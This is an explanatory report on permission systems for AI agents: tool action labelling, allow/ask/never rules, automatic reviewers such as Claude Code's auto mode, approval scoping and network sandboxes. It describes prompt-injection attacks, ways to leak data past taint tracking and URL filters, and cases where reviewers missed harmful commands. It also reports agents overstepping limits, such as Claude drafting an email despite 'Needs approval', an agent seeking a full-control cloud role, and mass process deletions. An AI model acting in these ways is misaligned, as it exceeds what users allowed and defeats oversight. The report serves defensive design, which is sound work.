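The OAuth-style method found the main action about as often as keywords did, but it rarely found the complete set of actions, presumably because a scope such as "write" covers several actions that the human labellers labelled separately. Such a scope is little help to someone who wants different rules for saving a draft and sending it.

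Yan had used 20 of the 120 tools to refine the language model's instructions. For the 100 tools it had not seen, the model got the complete set of action labels right 69.0% of the time. At that rate, a list of 40 tools would contain about 12 with errors in their action labels, though an ordinary list should have fewer because Yan deliberately chose difficult tools.

To test whether such errors would let through tools that should be blocked, Yan simulated a never rule for each action type, using the model's labels to decide what to block. The rules failed to block 14% of the tools they should have blocked, and wrongly blocked 4% of the tools they should have allowed. Sending the model's low-confidence answers to a person reduced the share of missed tools only to 11%, and raised needless interruptions from 4% to 7%. The model made most of the dangerous errors with high confidence, and only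 3 of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold.

The labels were also unstable for hard cases. When Yan ran the model ten times on each of ten difficult tools, five received different action labels across runs, while the labels for ten clear tools never changed. A consultant who reconnected a difficult tool could therefore find it under a different rule, even though neither the tool nor the rules had changed. Yan concludes that the method is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. The model could still draft the list, with a person checking the rows where a mistake would be serious.

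### What a particular call does

Labels drawn from a tool's description cover everything the tool can do, but the consultant needs to know what a particular call will do. Yan's system labels tools when it discovers them and stores the labels. It never looks at a call's inputs, such as the recipient or the amount.

The MCP specification includes an example tool called "execute_sql", which runs a query on a database. One query might count last year's bookings and another might delete them, but both go through the same tool with the same labels. A never rule for deletion therefore blocks the harmless count if "delete" is among the labels, and allows the deletion if that label is missing. The consultant's email tool has the same problem, since one label covers every message it can send.

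Yan's accuracy figures do not measure this gap, because the three human labellers also worked from descriptions, without running the tools or reading their code. If a description left out an effect, the labellers and the model could both miss it, and the model's answer would count as correct.

Someone therefore has to look at each call as well as each tool. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents*, propose software that translates every request into a record with ten fields, including the operation, the resource, the recipient, the quantity, the purpose and the class of data. A request fails if any field is missing, even one whose value would have been "none". The record also has to include default settings. If an airline's page adds insurance unless the buyer unticks a box, the purchase record should include the insurance.

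### Finding every route

Since the record describes an effect, it should look the same whether the agent clicked a button or ran a command. Zhu and Wang use this to write one policy for all routes. Their reference inventory has 12 families of effects:

- reading, writing and deleting documents;
- sending and deleting messages, and inviting someone to a channel;
- creating and cancelling calendar events;
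- creating and closing tickets (requests in a support system);
- recording an entry in a ledger;
- granting someone access.

Each family has one route through each of five interfaces, for a total of 60 routes: the graphical interface, the command line, a programming interface, a script and an MCP tool. In step 3 of the procedure, Zhu and Wang find these routes by starting where an effect becomes lasting, such as the calendar's database, and tracing back to every entry from which someone can request it. This is probably easier than starting from the entries, because a company has far fewer databases than buttons.

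The next job is to make sure that no route avoids the permission check. Zhu and Wang draw the inventory as a map of points and connections. For each route, let *u* be the entry and *d* the point where the effect becomes lasting. Let *C* be the set of checkpoints, and for any path *π* let *V*(*π*) be the set of points on it. The inventory passes only if, for each route,

*V*(*π*) ∩ *C* ≠ ∅ for every path *π* from *u* to *d*,

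that is, if every path contains at least one checkpoint. Software can test this by deleting the checkpoints from the map and looking for any path that survives. If the consultant's checks covered only the airline's checkout page, deleting that checkpoint would leave the booking command connected to the sale, and the test would fail.

Zhu and Wang also tie each approval to one route. Suppose the system approves buying a ticket through the checkout page, and the agent then switches to the booking command. The old approval lapses and the system evaluates the request again, because the two routes may have different defaults. It should reach the same decision if the effect is the same.

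Checking only the graphical interface gave the right answer in 576 of 1,732 test scenarios. Applying one policy to all the interfaces gave the right answer in 1,440. The 292 it got wrong involved agents that switched routes after approval, conditions that changed between approval and action, and harmful combinations of permitted steps. The full system got all 1,732 right. But Zhu and Wang wrote the scenarios around the failures their system is designed to prevent, and they have not released the code or the test cases. The result shows that the system meets its specification, but it can't be used to estimate how often the system would fail on a real computer.

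The guarantee covers only declared routes. When Zhu and Wang deleted routes from the inventory as a test, the software detected the deletions because it requires one route for each pairing of a family with an interface. It cannot detect an undeclared sixty-first route that never reaches a checkpoint. They say that anyone who finds such a route should make a new version of the inventory, and that the old guarantee never covered it.

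Free-form commands are outside the guarantee for the same reason. The software does not work out what an arbitrary program will do, so Zhu and Wang recommend either replacing an open command line with a limited set of defined operations or leaving the command line out of the protected system. For the consultant, those operations might be one command to search for flights and another to book one.

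Some routes also depend on other people's actions. This kind of inventory would probably record the consultant's email to the travel agency as a sent message, even though the email leads an agency employee to make a purchase on a computer where the consultant has no checkpoint. Only a person thinking about how money gets spent is likely to add that route to the right row.

### Effects that only combinations have

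Suppose the consultant lets the agent read the client's confidential project plan, which it needs to choose dates, and also lets it email the hotel. Both permissions are reasonable. The agent then asks the hotel for a quiet room and explains why by pasting a page of the plan into the email. It has disclosed part of a confidential document to an outsider, although neither permission mentions disclosure.

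Zhu and Wang handle this by labelling whatever the agent reads, so the contents of a confidential document carry the label "confidential". When the agent prepares a message, the software checks which labelled items went into it. If any are confidential and the recipient is outside the organisation, the software adds a further effect, disclosure, to the request. The message goes out only if the agent has permission for both the message and the disclosure. The label stays attached when the agent changes interfaces, so reading through a window and sending through an MCP tool gives the same result. In all 100 scenarios of this kind, the system allowed the reading and refused the sending.

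This works only if the software can tell what went into a message. Zhu and Wang acknowledge that information can also travel through the clipboard, screenshots, shared files or encoded text, and that each would need its own tracking. For example, the agent could share a folder with the hotel to send a booking form and later save the project plan in that folder. Together, these actions would disclose the plan to the hotel without any message for the software to inspect.

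A language model makes tracking harder still, because anything it has read may influence anything it writes later. A cruder method avoids the problem by treating the whole session as contaminated. The MCP maintainers' post quotes a proposal to mark each tool according to whether it reads private data, takes in untrusted content or can send data out. Once an agent has read untrusted content, the host would either block any action that could leak data or require a person to approve it. The attack described by Parkinson and colleagues combines all three of these properties, and the maintainers cite a demonstration that did so with a hostile calendar entry, a calendar server and a tool for running code.

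The marks make step 4 manageable. Forty tools form 780 pairs, more than anyone will examine, but marking forty tools and checking whether all three marks occur together takes only a few minutes. However, the three marks will occur together very often. The consultant's agent reads private mail, some of it from strangers, in its first minute of work, so nearly every later email or web form would need approval. The marks also cover only one kind of harmful combination, so the consultant still has to think of the others.

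### Keeping the list current

An accurate list can be out of date within a day. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, a server should notify subscribed hosts when its tools change. The MCP team announced with the July 2026 version that replies listing a server's tools now also include how long a host may reuse the list, which is five minutes in the specification's example.

The list can also depend on the host's current access, since a server may show only the tools that access permits. If the consultant makes the inventory while the agent has a narrow OAuth token and later approves a wider one, new tools may appear that nobody has examined.

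Zhu and Wang repeat the whole inventory whenever a command, script, tool or checkpoint changes. Each approval includes a digest, a short code computed from the inventory, so a change to the inventory invalidates every unused approval. As a simpler alternative, the consultant's software could save a digest of each tool's name, description and inputs, compare it with a new digest at the start of every session, and apply the default rule to any changed tool until someone has reviewed it.

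That would catch a new tool or a reworded description, but not a change in the code behind an unchanged description, because MCP's tool list does not include the code. The company behind "sync itinerary" could start emailing the plan to colleagues without changing the listing. Ordinary websites usually have no list to compare, and their owners can rearrange a checkout page at any time.

### Resource rules and action rules

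The consultant can use the list to write rules about effects or about the ways an agent can cause them. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction for a file in which a website's owner states what visiting agents may do. The distinction applies equally to a principal's own rules.

A *resource rule* in their sense concerns a particular part of a web page, such as a button or a form. It names an action, the part of the page, whether the action is allowed, and any conditions, such as a limit on frequency. A rule that lets an agent press an airline's "buy" button only with a person's approval could look like this:

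```
{
  "verb": "click_element",
  "selector": "#buy",
  "allowed": true,
  "modifiers": { "human_in_the_loop": true }
}
```

An *action rule* describes behaviour in ordinary language. One example forbids agents to impersonate an administrator. An agent could do this in a username, a message or a form, and no button corresponds to it.

Software can enforce a resource rule without relying on the model. Before the agent's browser clicks anything, the software looks up the rule and blocks the click if the rule forbids it. Action rules go into the model's instructions, and Marro and colleagues accept that this cannot guarantee compliance. They also warn that a hostile website could plant its own instructions in the file containing the rules, so an agent has to treat the file's contents with suspicion.

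An action rule such as "Never buy anything without asking me" covers every route to a purchase, including those the consultant has not thought of, but it depends on the model to recognise a purchase and to obey. The resource rule about the "buy" button holds every time, but only for that button. For each effect that the consultant wants to control, someone can write a resource rule for every route in the list's routes column, and keep the action rule for any routes that the list misses.

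Marro and colleagues built a tool that automates part of this translation. A website's owner writes a policy in plain language, such as not letting agents click links that contain the word "buy", and the tool searches the site for matching elements and generates rules for them. Such a translation can miss other actions that have the same effect. A rule against links containing "buy" would let the agent click one labelled "Reserve now", even if that link also charges the card.

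## Choosing between allow, ask and never

Once the consultant has a list of effects, they need to choose a rule for each one. The right rule depends on how much harm an unwanted effect would do and whether a reviewer would recognise it as unwanted, which is easy to take for granted.

### What makes an effect dangerous

An effect is more dangerous if nobody can undo it, the loss is large, the loss falls on other people, the agent can repeat it quickly, or it gives the agent new powers. Each criterion gives bad answers in some cases if people apply it mechanically.

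Felt and colleagues put reversibility first in their procedure for phones, and coding agents rely on it too. In Claude Code's *auto mode*, software reviews the agent's actions in the user's place. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), the agent can edit files inside the project folder without any review, because programmers can check those edits later in the project's history. The command `git reset --hard`, which returns a project's files to the last version in that history, is harder to classify. It can destroy a day's work, but only if the programmer hasn't recorded that work in the history. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the reviewing software now receives information about the state of the project before it assesses such a command. Whether an action is reversible therefore depends on the circumstances as well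 as the command. For example, the consultant can usually rebook a cancelled hotel room, but might not be able to during the week of a trade fair.

A designer can also make actions easier to reverse. Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, and the test system in *Shall We Approve?* (2026) rolls back any command that the reviewer blocks. Neither method can undo the effect of an email that the client has already read.

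The size of a loss is often hard to judge in advance. In a review of coding sessions, Anthropic had a model grade harm from 0 to 10, where 0 was a reversible change to a scratch file, 7 was something like deleting rows from a live database, and 10 was company-wide and irreversible, such as leaking all the source code. Everyday effects are harder to grade. Two of the actions in Yan's user study were buying a $25 airport lounge pass and posting publicly that the user was travelling. The post is free and the user can delete it, but it carries a small chance of serious loss, because a burglar who sees it learns that the home may be empty.

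An effect on other people should count as dangerous when someone who never agreed to the risk could lose something. Affecting other people isn't enough by itself, because nearly everything the Lisbon agent does affects someone else, and the consultant would have to approve every reply to a dinner invitation. Anthropic describes a user who told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a computing task. The agent picked the task with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to a colleague. The user would have lost nothing by approving that deletion, so an employer that writes rules for its staff should count the colleague's loss in full.

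Speed and repetition can turn a harmless action into a serious one. In one long session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to stop processes in about two thousand places at once and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Stopping one process is routine, and a reviewer who saw the actions one by one might have approved them all. But if the agent has misread the request, it repeats the same mistake in all two thousand places. The reviewer should treat the batch as a single action and consider the total loss it could cause.

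Actions that give an agent new powers are the hardest to assess because nothing has been lost yet. When a user at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, it tried to use a role with full control of the cloud account. An administrator could quickly withdraw that role, and granting it does no immediate harm, so it looks safe by the other four criteria. The danger is what the agent, or someone who hijacks it, could later do with the role. It makes sense to rate such an action by the most damaging thing the new power allows. Applied literally, though, this rule would forbid a programmer's agent to install any software. Anthropic's default rules block changes to the agent's own permission settings and the installation of new login keys, but they exempt software packages that the project already lists.

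### A decision rule

The criteria help to estimate a loss, but they do not say how large a loss justifies a prompt. A simple calculation can, if the consultant is willing to guess some numbers. For a given kind of action, let

- *q* be the chance that the action is unwanted,
- *L* the loss if an unwanted action goes ahead,
- *V* the value of a wanted action,
- *b* the share of unwanted actions that a reviewer stops,
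- *r* the share of wanted actions that the reviewer wrongly stops,
- *c* the cost of a prompt, mainly the reviewer's time.

A never rule gains nothing and loses nothing. An allow rule is worth (1 − *q*)*V* − *qL* on average. An ask rule is worth (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*)*V* − *q*(1 − *b*)*L* − *c*, because the reviewer stops some actions of both kinds and the prompt itself costs something. Comparing these values shows that asking beats allowing when

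*qbL* > *c* + (1 − *q*)*rV*,

that is, when the losses that the reviewer prevents exceed the cost of the prompt plus the value of the wanted actions that the reviewer stops by mistake. Never beats asking when

*q*(1 − *b*)*L* + *c* > (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*)*V*,

that is, when the losses that get past the reviewer, plus the cost of the prompt, exceed the value of the wanted actions that go ahead.

Suppose *q* = 0.05, *V* = $10 and *c* = $0.20, which are invented values. The values of *b* and *r* come from Yan's study, where people who reviewed every action stopped 59.6% of the unrequested ones and 5.9% of the required ones, so *b* = 0.596 and *r* = 0.059. The first condition becomes 0.0298*L* > 0.76, so asking is better than allowing when the possible loss is above about $26. The second becomes 0.0202*L* + 0.20 > 8.94, so forbidding is better than asking when it is above about $433. The consultant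 would allow an action with a possible loss of $15, ask about one of $100 and forbid one of $1,000.

The $10 for *V* is the value of having the agent book the flight to Lisbon, not the value of the flight itself, because a never rule stops only the agent and the consultant can still book the flight without it. For many errands, the value of using the agent is a few minutes saved.

The thresholds depend heavily on the guesses. If only one action in a hundred is unwanted, they rise to about $132 and $2,256. The rule also uses averages, so a consultant who could not afford to lose $400 should forbid actions at a lower threshold than the rule gives.

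The two conditions together also give a minimum standard for reviewers. Asking is the best choice at some size of loss only if

*b* > *r* + *c* / ((1 − *q*)*V*).

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is about 0.08, so if a reviewer stops fewer than about 8% of unwanted actions, the consultant should never choose "ask". The consultant should allow actions with a loss below $190 and forbid the rest.

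### What people do when the agent asks

Yan's study compared three ways of supervising an agent. The 113 participants lived in the United States, did not work in software, and joined through an online testing panel in August 2026. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of sorting email, getting to the airport and finishing the travel plans. The day's stated goals required 11 of the script's 18 actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other 7 were overreach: calling the airport to confirm the flight, adding $12 travel insurance, buying the lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet, posting publicly about the trip, reading bank transactions and reading private messages.

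In the first design, 34 people allowed or denied each action. In the second, 44 people supervised an assistant whose actions a language model had already reviewed. The model let 8 actions run and passed 10 to the participant, including all 7 cases of overreach. In the third, 35 people first chose allow, ask or never for each of the study's four categories (spending, sending, deleting and private information), and the software applied their rules.

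| Design | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Time spent on rules and prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person reviews every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Model reviews first | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Person sets standing rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

Participants completed 94.1% of the required actions in the first design and 96.9% in the second, and Yan reports that completion stayed high in the third. The people who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection and gained little in return. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who reviewed everything (95% confidence interval, 8.1 to 32.1 points). Their 14.5-point gap with the second design was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The time saved by standing rules could have been due to chance.

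People's choices mostly explain this. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow", and 16 of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four categories. The 35 people faced 245 cases of overreach in total. Their "never" rules blocked 31 and their "allow" rules permitted 15. The agent asked about the other 199, and people explicitly approved 133 of them. The agent therefore carried out 148 unrequested actions.

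People who objected strongly to a category could set it to "never" and stop seeing prompts about it, so the remaining prompts may have gone to more permissive users. That could explain some of the high approval rate, but not the weaker protection overall, because the 39.6% includes the actions that "never" rules blocked.

Some participants also went against their own earlier answers. Before the simulated day began, Yan had asked them how an assistant should handle similar actions. In 56 cases, a participant who had answered "never" was later prompted about a matching action, and in 24 of those cases the participant approved it. Every action in the private information category was overreach, so "never" would have had no downside, yet 23 of the 35 chose "ask". They could not have known this in advance, and keeping the choice open probably seemed prudent.

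Participants may have welcomed some of the overreach. When people reviewed every action, 30 of 34 approved the call to the airport. Excluding that call, the share of overreach they blocked rises from 59.6% to about 68%. The value of *b* in the example may therefore be too low for actions that people do not want.

The study has other limits. It was a scripted simulation of one day, with nobody's own money or messages at stake. The four categories were broad, so some people may have chosen "ask" because no narrower rule was available. The designs differed in several ways at once, so the study cannot show that writing rules caused the extra approvals. The standing-rules group was also too small at first, so Yan put all the later recruits into it instead of randomising them. Among the 94 people from the randomised phase, the gap between standing rules and reviewing everything was 25.0 points,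 so the later recruits do not seem to have produced the result, although only 16 of those 94 had set standing rules.

Participants felt equally in control in all three designs. A consultant who chooses "ask" for everything will probably feel safe too, but "ask" only postpones the decision until the agent has already proposed an answer. Yan recommends that before people choose, software show them typical actions that would trigger prompts.

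### How current products and proposals decide

Commercial agents often ask for approval. Michael and Roesner tried five of them in May and June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. In chat mode, ChatGPT required approval for every action that its permissions covered, and they found no way to approve anything in advance. In agent mode, where ChatGPT controls a remote browser, they found no permissions to set. It opened Gmail there without asking for approval, although the same access required approval in chat mode.

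The Claude chatbot offered the settings "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked", which look like allow, ask and never. But with "Needs approval" selected, Claude created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log showed a request marked as needing no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic. A draft does little harm, but a model made a decision the user had chosen to make, and the user could prevent this only by withdrawing access to the tool.

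Users of Claude Cowork, which works with files on the user's computer, could not withdraw access to a folder once they had granted it. A new session started without the permission, but the old session kept it, and users could reopen that session later. Codex let users switch automatic review on and off, but only for all tools at once. Michael and Roesner could not see the products' internal workings, and the details may already be out of date because these products change often.

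Most of the 21 proposals in the survey come from researchers. Twelve try to save users work. Six of these let people write rules in ordinary language, five predict the rules from the task or context without asking the user, and one learns from a few past decisions. Eleven proposals express rules in a formal language, and twelve enforce them without relying on a model's judgement during the task. No proposal fully combines saving users work, formal rules and this kind of enforcement. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. The lack of a clear way to do this in the other proposals is a serious omission if permissions tend to widen over time.

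### Automatic reviewers

Since that survey, Claude Code, a widely used agent, has moved away from asking. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that new terminal sessions in current versions start in auto mode. The older Manual mode asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or access the network.

Auto mode allows read-only tools and edits inside the project folder to run without review. Nearly everything else goes to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to block the action. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot argue for a bad action, and withholds the files and web pages the agent has read because they may contain planted instructions. The classifier's quick first stage leans towards blocking, and a second stage reasons about whatever the first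 flags.

Adding the second stage reduces wrongful blocks but misses more actions that should be blocked. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5%, and the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%. On 52 real actions that had gone beyond what an employee wanted, adding the second stage raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true share missed by the two stages together could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

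In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed set of changes to a program, the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. *Ajar* (2026) found that auto mode allowed every call tested when the instruction to make it was in the user's own message. Users would partly expect this, but a consultant who pastes a stranger's text into the chat may give that text the same authority. Anthropic has since added "hard denies", which act as never rules. In auto mode, the classifier should now block the agent from sending secrets or private code outside, even if the user requests it. To send them, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

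Anthropic also compared auto mode with 1,053 paid testers in a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, so people might be more careful with their own projects, and the comparison comes from the company that sells auto mode. Still, the decline fits the familiar pattern of people paying less attention to warnings they see repeatedly.

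Data from real use support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, so they may have used each mode for different work.

People seem to review plans more carefully than individual permission prompts. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission prompts. That may be because plans contain more mistakes. But a plan also shows the reviewer what the steps are for, so the consultant might do better to review one itinerary than twenty separate calls.

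Auto mode does much worse when requests are vague. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it independently with AmPermBench, 128 prompts for managing software systems. Each prompt made the user's goal clear but left open which resources the agent could touch or how risky the action was. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped, partly because edits inside the project folder never reach the classifier. This is compatible with Anthropic's 17%, since the prompts were ambiguous on purpose and the test predates later improvements. But it suggests that an instruction like "arrange the trip" would be hard for an automatic reviewer to judge.

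Auto mode also applies the same judgement to everyone unless users edit its settings. Rathee, Stepanov and colleagues built a reviewer that learns one user's preferences (*Pincer*, 2026). This "digital twin" is a second language model that keeps a record of the user's instructions, past approvals and the files used in earlier tasks. It grants access to files for one task at a time, and the operating system enforces its decisions. Like AC4A, it controls access to resources, so one decision covers every route to a file, including a program the agent has written. *Pincer* reports that auto mode's classifier blocks a command to delete everything but lets the agent run a harmless-looking script that contains the same command.

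An attacker could try to mislead the twin through the material it learns from, so Pincer takes three votes and grants access only if all three agree. For the first vote, the twin is given the user's own words and scrambled file names, so that an attacker can't get a file opened by giving it a name like "taxreturn2025-corrected.txt". The second vote adds the file's contents and the agent's reason for requesting it. The third compares the request with a policy that the twin drafted at the start of the task, which helps detect a task that grows step by step.

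Rathee and colleagues tested Pincer on synthetic histories of two invented users, a software developer and a litigator. When the agent requested a file that an attacker wanted, Pincer granted 28.4% of the requests for the developer and 8.1% for the litigator. Four other reviewing methods granted 48.9% to 63.5% for the developer and 16.0% to 32.6% for the litigator. Pincer also refused more legitimate requests than any of the other four, 10.3% for the developer and 9.1% for the litigator. Those four methods used roughly two to five times as much model text as an agent with no reviewer, and Pincer used two to three times as much as they did. The tests covered only files, so they do not show whether a twin could learn whom the consultant likes to email.

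The table compares these reviewers using the decision rule. It keeps the invented values of *q* and *V*, and sets the cost of a prompt to $0.20 for people and zero for software. Anthropic did not report how often its testers wrongly refused safe commands, so their rows use Yan's 5.9%.

| Reviewer | Unwanted actions stopped (*b*) | Wanted actions stopped (*r*) | Review beats allowing above | Never beats review above |
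|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan's participants, reviewing everything | 59.6% | 5.9% | $26 | $433 |
| Anthropic's testers, average | 13.6% | 5.9% | $112 | $202 |
| Anthropic's testers, after 50 prompts | 5% | 5.9% | Review is never best | Review is never best |
| Auto mode, on Anthropic's 2026 staff data | 83% | 0.4% | $1 | $1,113 |
| Pincer, developer | 71.6% | 10.3% | $27 | $600 |

The table shows how much the right rule depends on the reviewer. It doesn't rank the reviewers, because they faced different tests, and its dollar amounts are only as accurate as the guesses used to calculate them. With a fresh and attentive consultant, asking is best over a wide range of losses. After 50 prompts, the same person may fall below the 8% minimum, and a firm allow or never rule would then be better at every size of loss. Software that reviews cheaply and rarely blocks wanted actions is worth using even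 for small risks, but it misses enough that a loss of several thousand dollars would justify a never rule. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### How far one approval reaches

People who are asked the same question repeatedly will want to answer it once and for all. Most software lets them do so with a button such as "Always Allow", which usually covers the whole tool. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who lets an agent search a sales folder for prices and clicks "Always Allow". The permission applies to the search tool, not just the sales folder, so the agent can later search the user's entire home folder without a prompt and email what it finds.

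Their system, ConLeash, attaches the approval to a boundary instead. It describes every call by four things: where the data comes from (*i*), where it goes (*o*), whether it is sensitive (*t*), and the set of effects the call has, such as reading, writing or deleting (*E*). An earlier approval with the boundary (*i*′, *o*′, *t*′, *E*′) covers a new call only if

*i* ⊑ *i*′, *o* ⊑ *o*′, *t* ⊑ *t*′ and *E* ⊆ *E*′,

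where ⊑ means "falls within". A single file falls within its folder, for example, and the folder falls within the computer's local files. If any of the four conditions fails, the old approval does not apply.

Suppose the Lisbon agent wants to read the client's meeting notes. ConLeash would let the consultant approve that one file or the folder it is in. If the consultant chooses the folder, the agent can read the other ordinary files there without asking. It has to ask again before it reads a file elsewhere, changes one of the notes or sends one to the hotel. The approval also does not cover sensitive files in the same folder.

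When several rules cover a call, ConLeash follows the most specific one. If the most specific rules disagree, or no rule covers the call, it asks the user. The consultant can also write "never" rules in ordinary language, such as a ban on sending anything from the client's folder to outsiders, and no later approval overrides them. As in Zhu and Wang's system, the sensitivity label stays with the data, even when the agent compresses a file.

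In tests on 984 recorded sequences of tool calls, ConLeash let 98.3% of harmless calls through without a prompt and caught 99.4% of calls that went beyond an earlier approval. On 50 real agent sessions, it caught 278 of 291 such calls, or 95.5%. In a user study, 16 participants chose a lasting approval 3.5 times as often when it came with a boundary as when it covered a whole tool. This is encouraging after Yan's result because it suggests that people will make some decisions in advance if the rule is narrow enough. However, the group was small, and the higher rate of lasting approvals doesn't show that participants chose the right ones.

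A language model still translates some calls into the four descriptions, so ConLeash can apply its rules correctly to a wrong description. The boundary also can't include an amount, a number of uses or an expiry date. An agent with approval to delete files in one folder could delete two thousand of them without crossing the boundary. Where repetition or size matters, the consultant would have to add those limits to the approval separately.

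## Network access and starting other programs

Most entries on the consultant's list of effects concern one thing, such as spending money or telling the client something, but network access and the ability to start programs each make many effects possible. An agent with an unrestricted connection can pay, publish, disclose information or sign up on any website that accepts it. It can also do these things by starting other programs if it has an unrestricted command line, so careful rules for money and messages do little to limit the agent if the consultant also allows all commands for convenience.

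A loose rule for file access can defeat a tight rule for network access, and vice versa. Anthropic explains this for Claude Code's sandbox, which uses the operating system to restrict what the agent's commands can access. If the sandbox limited only file access, a hijacked agent could send out any private keys it could read. If it limited only network access, the agent could tamper with the computer until it gained network access.

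### What a network permission can limit

People usually write a network permission as a list of websites. It can also limit who opens the connection, what kind of request the agent makes, what data the request carries, and whether the other end is on the public internet or the local network.

Even the list of websites takes some care. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, accepts rules in a format described in OpenAI's *Permissions*. For the trip to Lisbon they might look like this:

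```
[permissions.trip.network]
enabled = true

[permissions.trip.network.domains]
"www.airline.example" = "allow"
"*.hotel.example" = "allow"
"reviews.hotel.example" = "deny"
```

The agent's commands can reach the airline's main site and every subdomain of the hotel's site except the one for guest reviews, which is blocked because a deny rule overrides an allow rule. They cannot reach "hotel.example" itself, because the pattern covers only subdomains. OpenAI points out that such rules do not determine whether an allowed site is trustworthy.

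A program can open connections or listen for connections from others. Deno, which runs JavaScript and TypeScript code, puts both under one network permission. Someone who grants that permission without naming any hosts, just to let a program look up fares, also lets it accept connections from other machines. The Lisbon agent has no reason to listen, but even if it only opens connections, the replies bring in text from strangers, which may contain planted instructions.

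Web requests also have a method. GET fetches a page, while POST submits something, such as a form or a file. A rule can allow only the methods that normally fetch, so the agent can look at a hotel's rooms but not submit the booking form.

Local connections can reach printers and televisions, which Android now protects with a separate permission. They can also reach programs on the agent's own computer, some of which accept commands from any other program on the machine without a password. Anthropic warns that a sandboxed command could use such a program to act outside the sandbox, so even a connection within the computer can give an agent new powers.

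### Reading can disclose information

An agent that is allowed to read web pages but not send anything can still disclose information, because it has to tell the site which page it wants, and the address can contain other information. A search for a room might use the address `hotel.example/search?city=lisbon&arrive=9-march`. The hotel then knows that someone plans to arrive on 9 March, although the agent only read a page. An address could also contain a passport number. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) notes that websites commonly log the addresses people request, so the information may stay there long after the agent has closed the page.

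Limiting the agent to existing addresses reduces the disclosure but does not eliminate it. If the agent can choose among *N* existing pages, each request reveals at most log₂ *N* bits, or about 10 bits for a site with 1,000 pages. A nine-digit passport number contains about 30 bits, so a single request could not reveal all of it, but several could.

Reading a web page can also change things. Many emails contain a link that confirms a booking or cancels a subscription as soon as someone opens it. A rule that allows only GET requests would let the agent open that link.

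OpenAI's Safe Url safeguard checks the data being sent instead of the destination. According to OpenAI, it tries to detect when a request would pass something the assistant learned in the conversation to a third party. It then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to try another way. This suits the consultant better than a ban on all disclosure, since searching for a room requires revealing some dates. However, someone still has to decide which disclosures are acceptable, for example that the hotel needs the dates but not the client's name.

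Codex avoids many live requests because its search tool, by default, uses an index of web results that OpenAI maintains, as OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains. This is mainly meant to reduce the agent's exposure to planted instructions. It should also mean that the websites receive no request from the agent, although OpenAI still receives the search terms. However, stored results are of little use to the consultant for finding today's fares.

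### Approved sites where anyone can post

A site that an agent needs to read may also let anyone publish. Programmers' agents often download software from GitHub, for example, where anyone with an account can post. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let private data leak. In Codex's cloud version, users can choose a preset list of about 70 domains that software projects often need. The list, in OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, includes GitHub and two similar sites, GitLab and Bitbucket.

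OpenAI lets users combine the list with a rule that allows only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, which normally just fetch data. This blocks the ordinary ways of posting data, but it also blocks some harmless work. Many search forms use POST, and git usually does too when it downloads a project from GitHub over the web.

A finer rule would let the agent post to the user's own project and nowhere else. A list of domains cannot express this because other projects are also on github.com. The software would have to read the rest of the address, and often the account details too, but encryption hides these from a filter that reads only the site's name, as Claude Code's does by default. A filter that decrypts the traffic can apply finer rules, but it also has access to every password and card number that passes through it.

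A hotel review site poses the same problem. Reading reviews helps the agent choose a hotel, but if the consultant is signed in, permission to use the whole site would also let the agent publish a review in the consultant's name.

### Network settings in Codex and Claude Code

Both products place a filter, called a proxy, between the agent's commands and the internet. The table compares Codex on a user's own computer with Claude Code after the user turns on its sandbox, which is off by default.

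| | Codex | Claude Code with its sandbox on |
|---|---|---|
| Initial setting | No network access for commands | An empty list of approved hosts |
| A command needs a new host | The user or an automatic reviewer decides | The user decides, or a classifier in auto mode |
| An approved name leads to a private address, such as a printer's | Blocked unless the user changes a setting | Allowed, unless the address belongs to the computer itself or to a few special local ranges |
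| Programs that a command starts | Same limits | Same limits |
| Tools that follow other rules | App connectors, MCP servers, browser control | Web-fetching tool, MCP servers, hooks (commands the user has set to run automatically) |
| The sandbox cannot enforce the limits | Refuses to run the command (on a Mac) | Runs commands without a sandbox if it cannot start, unless the user has changed this |

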